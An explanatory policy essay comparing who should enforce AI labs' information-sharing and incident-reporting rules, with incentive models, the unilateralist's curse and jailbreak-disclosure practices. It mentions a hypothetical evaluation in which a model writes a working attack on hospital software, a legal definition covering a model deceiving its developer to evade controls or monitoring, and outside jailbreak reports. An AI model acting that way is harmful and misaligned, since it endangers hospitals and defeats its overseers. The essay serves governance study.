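# Who should enforce information-sharing rules at AI labs: the lab, an industry coalition, an outside overseer or the law

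## What is an information-sharing policy at an AI lab, and who could enforce it?

An information-sharing policy sets out what an AI lab may publish, what it must withhold and what it must tell particular recipients. "Lab" here means a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies produce dual-use information, meaning findings, methods and models that can be used for good or harm. They are also usually the first to learn that one of their systems has a dangerous ability or has acted outside its instructions. The lab itself, a coalition of labs, an outside overseer or a government could enforce the policy, and the choice affects what the lab shares, how fast and with whom.

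In a hypothetical case, a lab runs an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do) on a model it has not yet released. A tester with little security training asks the model to find a flaw in software that runs hospital networks and write a working attack on it, and the model does both. Nobody has been harmed, and nobody outside the lab has used the model.

At least five groups might need to know. The lab's own staff do, because knowing would change how they guard the model and decide on its release. Rival labs may have a model with the same ability and no test that would show it. The owners of the exposed systems, here the hospitals, could fix the flaw with the software maker's help. A government could warn other operators and prepare for attackers who get the same ability from another model. The public has an interest too, although publishing a full account of the attack would help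 attackers as well as defenders.

Two kinds of rule apply to this finding. A restriction rule limits who may receive dangerous information, so the attack code stays with the six people working on it. A disclosure rule requires the lab to pass risk information to someone who can act on it, so the software's maker hears about the flaw within a day. Both can apply to a single message. Computer emergency teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which gives each warning a colour that shows how far the recipient may pass it on, from white (anyone) to red (nobody else). *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields handle dual-use information, describes the scheme and notes that sharing is never all or nothing. A lab can release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or only the ability to query it, or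 only the news that it can do a certain thing. It can also choose the audience and the date.

A restriction rule fails when one person talks. Wasil and colleagues suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 99.5% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. If 500 people know the secret, the chance of a leak is 92%. If 100 people know, it is about 39%, or 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> (the paper gives 60%, which is the chance that the secret holds). A disclosure rule fails when the people who know stay silent, which is much harder to see from outside because an evaluation result that the lab filed away doesn't turn up on the internet, as leaked attack code can.

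Wasil and colleagues also point out that a lab can publish later what it has withheld, but cannot take back what it has published. This is a good reason for a rule that restricts sharing to default to waiting when in doubt, as with a paper on training methods. The same default is dangerous in a rule that requires disclosure. The warning about the hospital flaw, for example, loses most of its value on the day someone else finds the flaw.

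### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" to mean several activities at once. The brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three of them. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The last row applies the distinction to the invented case.

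| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | Continuously, usually before anything has gone wrong | After a qualifying event, within a fixed time | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all the parties | Usually from the company to an authority | Depends on the event |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
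| Hospital case | The lab tells other labs what its model can do | An attacker has used the model on a hospital, and the lab notifies an authority | The lab cuts off the attacker and helps to limit the damage |

From here on, an incident means an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits people had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead counts near misses as incidents. It also distinguishes two earlier stages, a hazard (a dangerous condition in a system) and a situation (that condition once it meets the outside world). The hospital finding is a hazard on this scale, two stages short of a near miss.

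That matters because a lab must report an event only if it crosses a threshold set by law or agreement. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident. The OECD and EU AI Act definitions require harm to have already occurred. California's SB 53, whose definition New York's RAISE Act adopts, also covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially greater catastrophic risk. The hospital finding seems to fit none of these definitions, since the model wrote an attack that a tester had asked for. Other duties in the same laws may cover such a result, but the duty to report incidents probably does not.

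The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. It argues that a broad reporting requirement would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early signals. The worry is reasonable, though a broader duty would bind the Forum's own members. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Dixon and Frase, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite for the opposing view, want mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity.

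Companies tend to promise voluntary sharing in noncommittal language. In 2023 AI companies told the White House that they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on dangerous capabilities, among other risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) judges their conduct against that commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule for cases where it assesses that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The evaluation gave that part of the framework 50% and called the language fairly vague. Under a rule like this, the company decides whether the risk is material, which information is relevant and which authority is appropriate, so an outsider would struggle to show that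 it had broken the rule.

### Who needs which information

The five groups in the hospital case should not all get the same message. The software's maker needs the flaw itself. A rival lab needs the test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out a general scheme along these lines. (Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two co-authors were employees there, so the scheme comes partly from inside the industry.)

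One proposal sorts what a developer knows into three categories. "Development and deployment" covers the model's architecture, training data, computing resources, current and upcoming training runs, and uses. "Risks and harms" covers safety test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. "Mitigations" covers technical safeguards and the company's internal risk management. Governments would receive all three categories. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the last two, because the first contains commercial secrets.

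Officials can use shared information to design rules and order further tests, and they do both badly if they know only what companies choose to publish. Other developers can use it to run the same evaluation on their own models and tighten their safeguards. Independent experts in universities and civil society advise both officials and developers, and supply knowledge in fields where a government has few experts.

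In Kolt and colleagues' cybersecurity example, evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks counts as information on risks and harms, so the hospital finding would go to government, participating developers and experts. The list of training datasets and the locations of the data centres would go to government alone. Kolt and colleagues concede that the boundary between the categories is blurry, because a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and a capability. The hospital finding raises a similar problem, because a rival that learns exactly how the testers drew the attack out of the model may learn how to build a model that attacks well.

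The scheme therefore sets conditions on recipients. A developer gets information only if it contributes information, which gives companies a reason to join and stops those that don't contribute from free-riding. A government body should be able to keep the information secret, understand it and act on it impartially. The lab may share information with one agency and not another. Competitors may receive a report without the lab's name on it, although the evaluation can sometimes reveal which lab it is.

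This scheme leaves out two of the five groups, the owners of exposed systems and the public. Presumably the government would warn the hospitals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such a second step for adverse-event reporting, which other fields use to collect reports of malfunctions and unforeseen hazards. In that step, a summary of common events may go to agencies, to companies up and down the supply chain, or to the public. A clearinghouse is a body that receives reports, judges their urgency and passes them to those who need them. The hospitals stay exposed during each hand-off.

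### Four possible enforcers

An enforcer interprets a rule, checks compliance and imposes consequences, so a ministry that only receives voluntary briefings is not an enforcer.

In 2023, Wasil and colleagues listed four candidates for enforcing such a policy: an individual lab, a group of labs, external third parties that oversee the industry, and binding government regulation. They thought any of the four could implement their proposals for a review board, a risk questionnaire and a repository for delayed publication. "For simplicity", they wrote each proposal as if for a single lab, and they left it to later work to explore how coalitions and policymakers might implement them. They expected the best arrangement to combine several levels but did not compare them.

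In the hospital case, a manager who buried the finding would have to fear different people under each arrangement. Under the lab's own rule, the manager would answer to superiors. In a coalition, the lab would answer to its competitors, who could shut it out of the next exchange of information. An outside overseer could be an auditor with a contract or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Either could ask for the test records and withdraw its approval. Under a statute, the lab would answer to a regulator or a court.

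An institution can fall into more than one of these categories. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. It considers industry-led consortia, government-facilitated forums and public-private hybrids as possible hosts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

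### What an enforcer has to do, and how to judge it

The enforcer has five tasks. It must set the threshold for reporting, such as whether a finding counts if the model merely speeds up an expert or only if it lets a novice attack a hospital. It must receive reports, which requires a known contact who is available even on weekends. It must protect the reports, since a collection of them amounts to a list of possible attacks. It must check the reports by reading the test logs or running the tests again, because developers may misreport by accident or on purpose. And it must penalize labs that don't report, or they will have an advantage over labs that do.

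Punishing labs for failing to report can backfire. If a lab is also punished for what its reports reveal, it has a reason to write less or to look less hard for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from rigorous testing. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. But the goals don't always conflict. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and mandatory removal of identifying details. A safe harbour is a similar promise by the enforcer not to punish good-faith reporting, or to punish it less.

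Eight yardsticks serve to compare the four enforcers.

| Yardstick | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | How much of what matters gets reported, and by how many kinds of people? |
| Speed | How long does it take from the lab's discovery until someone can act on it? |
| Candour | Do reports include the embarrassing and uncertain parts? |
| Secrecy | Does dangerous detail stay with the intended recipients? |
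| Expertise | Can the enforcer understand and test what it receives? |
| Enforceability | Can it detect a breach and impose a cost that a lab would change its behaviour to avoid? |
| Adaptability | How quickly can the rule change when the models do? |
| Legitimacy | Do the people who bear the risk have reason to accept its authority? |

Several of these conflict. Wide coverage requires many reporters, but secrecy is easier with few. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A short deadline gets a warning out sooner, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that reports will be unreliable if they must include a finished analysis of the cause by then. Adaptability can come at the expense of legitimacy, since a lab can rewrite its own rule in an afternoon because it doesn't need anyone else's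 consent, including the hospitals'.

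## What incentives does an enforcer have to correct?

When a lab finds something dangerous, it may keep the warning to itself, because reporting burdens the lab and mostly helps others. Disclosure rules address this problem. The lab may also release a model or method that most other labs would have held back, which is the problem restriction rules address.

### When reporting pays

Take the lab whose unreleased model wrote a working attack on hospital software. If the lab considers only its own interests, it reports the finding when

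b + qF > c

Here b is what the lab gains by reporting, such as help with a fix or access to other labs' findings. The harm it suffers by reporting is c, which covers damage to its reputation, legal liability and whatever rivals gain from the report. F is the penalty for staying silent, including the customers the lab loses if the cover-up becomes public, and q is the chance that someone detects the silence.

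In an invented example, a report is worth $2 million to the lab and costs it $10 million. If the lab says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the story gets out anyway, which would cost it $5 million. The left side comes to 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, which is less than 10, so the lab stays silent. An internal rule hardly changes this. The lab can use it to punish a manager who buries the finding, but if the chief executive would rather not report, nobody inside the lab will penalize the company. The other three enforcers each change the calculation.

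| Enforcer | What changes | b | q | F | b + qF | c | Does the lab report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab itself | Nothing | 2 | 10% | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | No |
| Coalition | Reciprocity raises b, confidentiality lowers c | 5 | 10% | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | No |
| Outside overseer | Audits raise q | 2 | 60% | 5 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Law | Fines raise F | 2 | 10% | 50 | 7 | 10 | No |

With these numbers, no enforcer succeeds alone. Even an auditor who caught every silence would fail, because a certain penalty of $5 million only brings the left side to 7. A law without auditors would need a penalty above $80 million. But q and F multiply, so audits and fines together bring the left side to 32. A coalition that hires the auditor brings it to 8, just enough to exceed a cost of 7. Other numbers would change which enforcers succeed, but a large fine always has little effect if nobody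 checks.

Experience with breach-notification laws, which require companies to report when someone has broken into their data, suggests that F and c both matter. According to *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, enforced sanctions produce compliance, and fear of reputational damage is a major reason companies don't comply. Fewer than 0.05% of American companies reported a breach over the eight years it covers, while 88% of companies in a British survey had suffered data theft in 2009. The gap doesn't show how many breaches companies concealed, because the two figures come from different countries, the American dataset is incomplete and some companies never noticed their breaches.

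Unnoticed breaches are a particular problem for q. An auditor who finds no record of the hospital test can't easily tell whether the lab deleted it or never ran it. Laube and Böhme (2016) built an economic model of breach reporting in which audits cannot distinguish concealed breaches from unnoticed ones. They found that, even under optimistic assumptions about how much reporting helps, a regulator may struggle to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm. Penalizing labs for breaches they didn't notice would punish honest labs, but exempting those breaches would let a lab protect itself by not looking.

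Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose test results might deter labs from testing. In an earlier model, from Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms with a duty to share instead spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. The equivalent for a lab would be to run many tests for dangerous abilities and do little to remove them. Which happens probably depends on whether the enforcer treats ignorance as an excuse.

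### Why labs leave the work to others

The benefit b is small partly because most of the value of a warning goes to someone else. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyzes the consequences for two firms that each spend money on security. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other.

If someone could force the firms to share, both would be better off. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firms spend 10 and 8 when neither shares. With sharing fixed at a quarter of the first firm's information and half of the second's, they spend about 6.9 and 6.3 and are as secure as before. (The paper prints 6.99 for the first firm, but its formula gives 6.86.) Their combined costs would be lowest if they spent 6.41 and 8.45. The second firm underspends because it ignores the protection its work gives the first.

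The result is worse when firms choose how much to share. In the only equilibrium, where neither firm wants to change its choice, both share nothing. If firm A shares more, firm B relies on A's work and cuts its own spending. B then has less useful information to give A, so A's costs go up. The same happens to B if it shares more. Gordon and colleagues get this result while assuming that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. Labs compete for the same customers, so they have a further reason not to share.

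Gordon and colleagues propose combining a charge with a subsidy. A sharing organisation would bill each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then care about the others' losses as much as its own, and if everyone behaved well, the charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. But the organisation would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending and sharing affect the chance of a breach. That effect seems hard to estimate when the information shared is the result of a test of whether a model can attack hospitals. Kolt and colleagues suggest letting labs receive information only if they contribute some, which is cruder but more practical. However, a lab could contribute something harmless and withhold an embarrassing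 finding.

When Gordon and colleagues wrote, the US government was already promoting Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies in one industry exchange security warnings. Membership and reporting were voluntary. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

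In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more hopeful about voluntary sharing because their model includes customers. Two firms with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then they set prices. When one firm shares, customers trust its rival's product more, so the rival can charge more, which lets the sharing firm raise its own prices too. Firms with similar products gain the most from avoiding a price war, so they share more. Larger firms also share more, because they gain on more sales.

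All this holds only if sharing makes customers more willing to buy. If it makes them less willing, both firms share nothing. AI labs could face either reaction. A hospital might be reassured to hear that labs work together to test whether their models can write attacks on its software, or it might avoid AI altogether once it learns that the models can.

Sharing can also help a competitor too much. If the information lowers a rival's security cost per sale, the rival can cut its prices, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms then have less reason to share. Some AI safeguards, such as filters that check each query, cost money every time someone uses the model. By this logic, a lab would rather give rivals a test to run once than a cheaper way to filter queries.

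In the model, firms share the least when they act separately. They would share more under a coalition that maximises their joint profits, and the most under a planner who also counted the benefit to customers. So a coalition that seeks only profit is still an improvement on firms acting separately, provided it doesn't also fix prices, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

The organisation that receives reports also affects c, because its promise of confidentiality lowers c only as far as labs believe it. Gal-Or and Ghose recount two episodes from 2003 involving CERT, a US centre for reporting internet security problems. In one, a security company cut ties with CERT after claiming that CERT had passed the company's vulnerability reports to third parties. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

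### When silence counts against a lab

One argument is that labs would disclose without any enforcer, because outsiders read silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose five labs have tested their models for the ability to attack hospitals, and each got a different grade from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous). Customers know that the results exist but haven't seen them, so they assume each lab got the average, 3. The lab with a 1 publishes to stand out. The average of the remaining four is now 3.5, so the lab with a 2 publishes too. This continues until only the lab with a 5 is silent, and everyone can work out its result. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a related idea, that a company can report a breach to show customers that it takes security seriously.

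The argument works best for routine tests that everyone knows a lab has run. It fails for a surprise like the hospital finding, since labs with nothing to report are silent too. If one lab in ten has such a finding and none of them reports it, a customer who hears nothing from a lab should still assume a one-in-ten chance that the lab has one.

The burden of disclosure also has to be small. In the example, the safest lab gains two grades by publishing, and if the burden outweighs that gain, no lab will publish first. Customers must be able to check the claim, which may require test details that would show an attacker what to try. They also have to care about the result. A bank that buys a coding assistant may not mind that the same model could attack a hospital, because the bank doesn't bear that risk.

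An enforcer can learn more from a lab's silence if it requires every lab to state, by a fixed date, whether it ran a certain test and whether it has anything to report. A lab would then have to lie to hide a bad result, and an auditor who later finds the test log can prove a lie more easily than a failure to report.

### One optimist is enough

Restriction rules face a different difficulty, because one lab can release something that all the others have withheld. Suppose that five labs have found the same method and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each lab considers the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If the labs judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is the remaining 41%. For n labs that each misjudge with probability p, it is

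1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With ten labs the chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the paper's example, the true value of an action is one standard deviation below zero, which gives each agent a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that someone acts is about 50%.

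Nobody in these examples is greedy or careless, but real labs earn money and prestige from releases, which probably pushes p up. If p rose from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five labs releases would rise from 41% to 67%. Publishing training methods can also raise n, because it helps others develop something dangerous that they could release. Wasil and colleagues add that open publication favours incautious groups, because even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI were careful, the least careful 10% might still be the most likely to deploy a powerful model.

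The formula assumes that the labs' mistakes are independent. Labs hire from the same pool and use similar tests, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance of a release would be only 10%, but consulting one another would no longer help.

The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group must agree. Suppose a coalition of five labs requires unanimity before it warns anyone. If each lab independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful warning, the coalition would block about 41% of useful warnings.

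### What conformity costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe several ways to apply it. Under this principle, someone who acts for the common good and could take or block an action alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group no longer acts or blocks too often.

Labs could pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. That may resolve the disagreement, but sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share.

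A lab could instead correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. If it is about to publish what every other lab has withheld, it should suspect that its estimate is the most optimistic. In one version of the model, where both the true value and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four.

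The labs could also leave the decision to a vote, an institution or the law, even when they disagree with the result. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In the five-lab example, a majority vote would cut the chance of a harmful release from 41% to about 0.9% if the labs' errors are independent. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though it would not protect against that person's mistakes. National law works similarly within one country, but the most permissive country can still go ahead alone.

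It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the vote tilts towards those who favoured going ahead if it leaves out organisations that could have built a dangerous system but decided not to because they thought it unwise. They also raise the case for giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, which here would include the hospitals.

Conformity does harm when the cautious majority is wrong. Suppose that a safety finding is worth publishing, but each of five labs has a 60% chance of misjudging it as too dangerous. If the labs act separately, at least one publishes it 92% of the time, but under majority vote it comes out only 32% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity might not have done well historically. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access would presumably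 have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that people already conform too much, because of loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ideas, and that a general rule of conformity would make this worse. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but holds that its dangers are already widely understood. One reader's comment on the essay matters more for AI labs. It points out that the model assumes everyone wants the common good, while many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Managers voting on whether to report a finding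 their own lab had buried would be in the same position. Conformity is therefore a poor rule for deciding whether to tell an authority that attack code exists, even though it is reasonable for deciding whether to publish the code.

Armstrong (2016) also limits the principle in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, arguing that a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most where there is no later check, as with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought AI in 2016 did not combine all three, but that future AI would. On this view, a lab needs less outside approval to offer a model it can withdraw the next day than to publish the model's weights.

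### Wider circles leak more

The chance of a leak follows the same formula as the curse, with people in place of labs. If each person is 99.5% reliable, as Wasil and colleagues assume, the chance of a leak is 3% among the six people who know about the hospital attack and 39% among 100 people. Careful selection and training help a great deal. If they made each person 99.9% reliable, the chance among 500 people would fall from 92% to 39%.

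The risk of a leak affects the decision to report. In the earlier example, a coalition with an auditor brought the left side of the condition to 8, against a cost of 7, but that cost left out leaks. Suppose that reporting spreads the attack code from six people to 100 across several labs and agencies, and that a leak would cost the lab $5 million. The chance of a leak rises by 36 percentage points, which adds about 1.8 to the cost, so the lab again does not report. If only 15 people receive the code and the other 85 learn only that the model can carry out the attack, the added cost is about 0.2 (assuming that a leak of that fact alone does little damage), and the lab reports.

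## What can one lab achieve by enforcing its own rules?

A lab can act on a dangerous finding before anyone outside knows about it. In the hospital case, it could confine the attack code to six people within an hour and hold back any paper describing the test. It already has the logs and employs people who understand them. But those people work for the company whose conduct they have to judge, and the company can change the rule.

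A lab could adopt the three proposals by Wasil and colleagues on its own. They concede that a lab could also game all three and that success depends partly on the lab's sincerity.

### A review board

The catastrophic risk review board would have at least one member from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams, and it could consult outsiders. It would have a set number of weeks to examine a paper or model before release. Ideally, researchers would talk to the board much earlier, for example before a large training run, because a finished paper is harder to withhold.

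In one example, five volunteers first read the abstract and skim the paper. They approve most papers at this stage. At the publication rates of the time, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review. In a full review, the volunteers read the whole paper, consider its short-term and long-term consequences, and advise leadership to publish it, withhold it or remove some details. Each lab would decide whether the advice is binding.

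A board slows publication and takes up safety researchers' time, though a two-week deadline would limit both the delay and the workload. Retaliation is a bigger problem. A reviewer who knows that the chief executive is excited about a model may expect to suffer for objecting to it. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous paper. If they judge independently and speak freely, the chance that leadership hears at least one objection is 97%. If each reviewer who sees the danger independently keeps quiet half the time, the chance falls to 73%. If the chief executive's enthusiasm instead makes all three keep quiet at the same time, in half of all cases, it falls to 49%.

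A binding vote doesn't help if the board's members are afraid to use it. Wasil and colleagues mention that an outside organisation could eventually run the board, in which case its members would no longer depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

### A questionnaire

Before a major release, the researchers would also answer written questions about possible misuse, long-term catastrophic risks, the effect on competition between labs, and alternatives to full disclosure. Leadership would read the answers, perhaps with the board.

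Wasil and colleagues borrow the idea of checklists from aviation and surgery, where they help people catch dangers and, in some hospital studies, reduce deaths from complications. The comparison is imperfect because a surgical team can confirm that it has the right patient, but a researcher has to guess what a rival would do with a training method.

The researchers may also fill in the questionnaire after they have decided to publish, and find reasons to support the decision. The completed questionnaire would then make a careless release look careful. A lab could test for this by counting how often the answers led it to change or delay a release. If they never did, the questionnaire probably has little effect on the lab's decisions.

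### Responsive release

Responsive release is a form of delayed publication for findings that would help others build more powerful models, such as a new architecture. The researchers write the paper, briefly explain why they are withholding it, and store both documents in an encrypted private repository with a timestamp. If another team publishes the same finding or one close enough, the lab releases its paper. If nobody does within a set period, the researchers may publish anyway.

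The timestamp lets researchers prove that they made a discovery first. Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, which he later unscrambled into the Latin for "as the extension, so the force". A lab today could publish a hash, a short code computed from the paper. Readers can't work out the paper from the hash, but once the paper is released they can use it to confirm that the lab hasn't altered the text.

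The researchers would still have to share the credit with the team that published first, and someone would have to decide which papers count as similar. The delay could also hold up useful safety research, so Wasil and colleagues suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption. The delay would not solve the unilateralist's curse either, because the secret lasts only until the most optimistic lab publishes. The second paper may then add to the harm by confirming the first and supplying details it left out.

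For the hospital flaw, responsive release would be a terrible rule, because the warning would reach the software's maker too late.

### What labs have withheld

A lab can restrict information without anyone else's cooperation, and some had done so before Wasil and colleagues wrote. In 2022 the AI company Conjecture published an internal policy with three levels of information: secret, for named individuals; private, for a broader defined group; and public, for anyone. Staff learned only what their work required.

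OpenAI took a different approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing a small version first and then larger ones over nine months. It used the time to watch for misuse and update its view of the risks. Staged release gives a lab some evidence about the risks before it releases the full model, which it can't undo. But misuse of a small model may be a poor guide to misuse of a larger one, and the delay achieves less if a rival releases an equivalent model in the meantime.

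When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. The same doubt applies to Google DeepMind, which reportedly tightened its publication review in 2025. A lab has a commercial reason to keep its training methods from rivals even if they pose no danger, so it will probably do a good job of enforcing a rule against sharing them. It has much less reason to enforce a rule that delays a product or reveals an embarrassing test result.

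### Who gets a dangerous capability first

In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. Four Comcast employees wrote in an essay for Aspen Digital that developers alone decide who gets such early access. The employees want public criteria instead.

No lab knows all the software that hospitals, power grids and phone networks run, so it may overlook an entire sector. The maker of an obscure hospital program could remain exposed until similar models became widely available. Organisations denied access can't tell whether the lab considered them low-risk or preferred its own customers, and they are left at a disadvantage to competitors that have it. The essay also warns that labs may release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them.

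The proposed framework would answer five questions in public:

- Who is eligible?
- What must recipients do in return?
- In what order does access expand?
- Who coordinates the process?
- Who sets the rules and the penalties for misuse?

The model for this is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a publicly known procedure in which a researcher reports a software flaw privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing.

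A lab could publish its criteria without revealing anything about an attack, so secrecy is a weak excuse for not publishing them. Comcast has an interest here, since a large telecommunications company would probably qualify under criteria based on national importance. Publishing the criteria wouldn't stop a lab from applying them selectively, so a hospital that the lab turned down would still need somewhere to appeal.

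### How labs treat reports from outsiders

Outsiders also find flaws that labs have missed, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens when a researcher tries to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write partly from experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several labs.

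| Lab | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions or result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The lab must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone can report, tell other affected labs and publish once the timing is agreed with Anthropic |
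| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated reply |
| Meta | None through its security programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |

The non-disclosure agreements are meant to stop attackers from using a jailbreak before the lab has fixed it. But Anthropic's weapons programme also forbids researchers from discussing jailbreaks it has already resolved, unless Anthropic consents. If the same jailbreak works on another lab's model, it isn't clear that the researcher may warn that lab, even though a good disclosure rule would require the warning.

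Labs also decide for themselves how severe a reported flaw is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many labs, but he finds that the labs still dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs. Liability may make matters worse, since a written record that a lab knew about a flaw could help someone sue it. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

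A lab can adopt better rules, as Anthropic did with its more open cyber programme. It set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to that pressure, because Anthropic kept the strict agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks, which are at least as dangerous as cyber ones. They want all labs to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix.

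### How well labs keep voluntary promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores the 16 companies that signed the commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and uses evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors scored every case separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

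On information sharing, all 16 companies got credit for belonging to a forum, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies, and seven for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

That last result could be too harsh, because a company that briefed officials privately would get no credit, and the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. It could also be too generous, because OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point by signing agreements that let the institute test their models, which doesn't show that either passed on a warning.

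Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and half scored zero, which fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.) Companies' silence about how they protect weights is partly defensible, since describing their security in detail would help a thief.

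*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure, covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The researchers asked each company for a report and compiled the evidence themselves for six of them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

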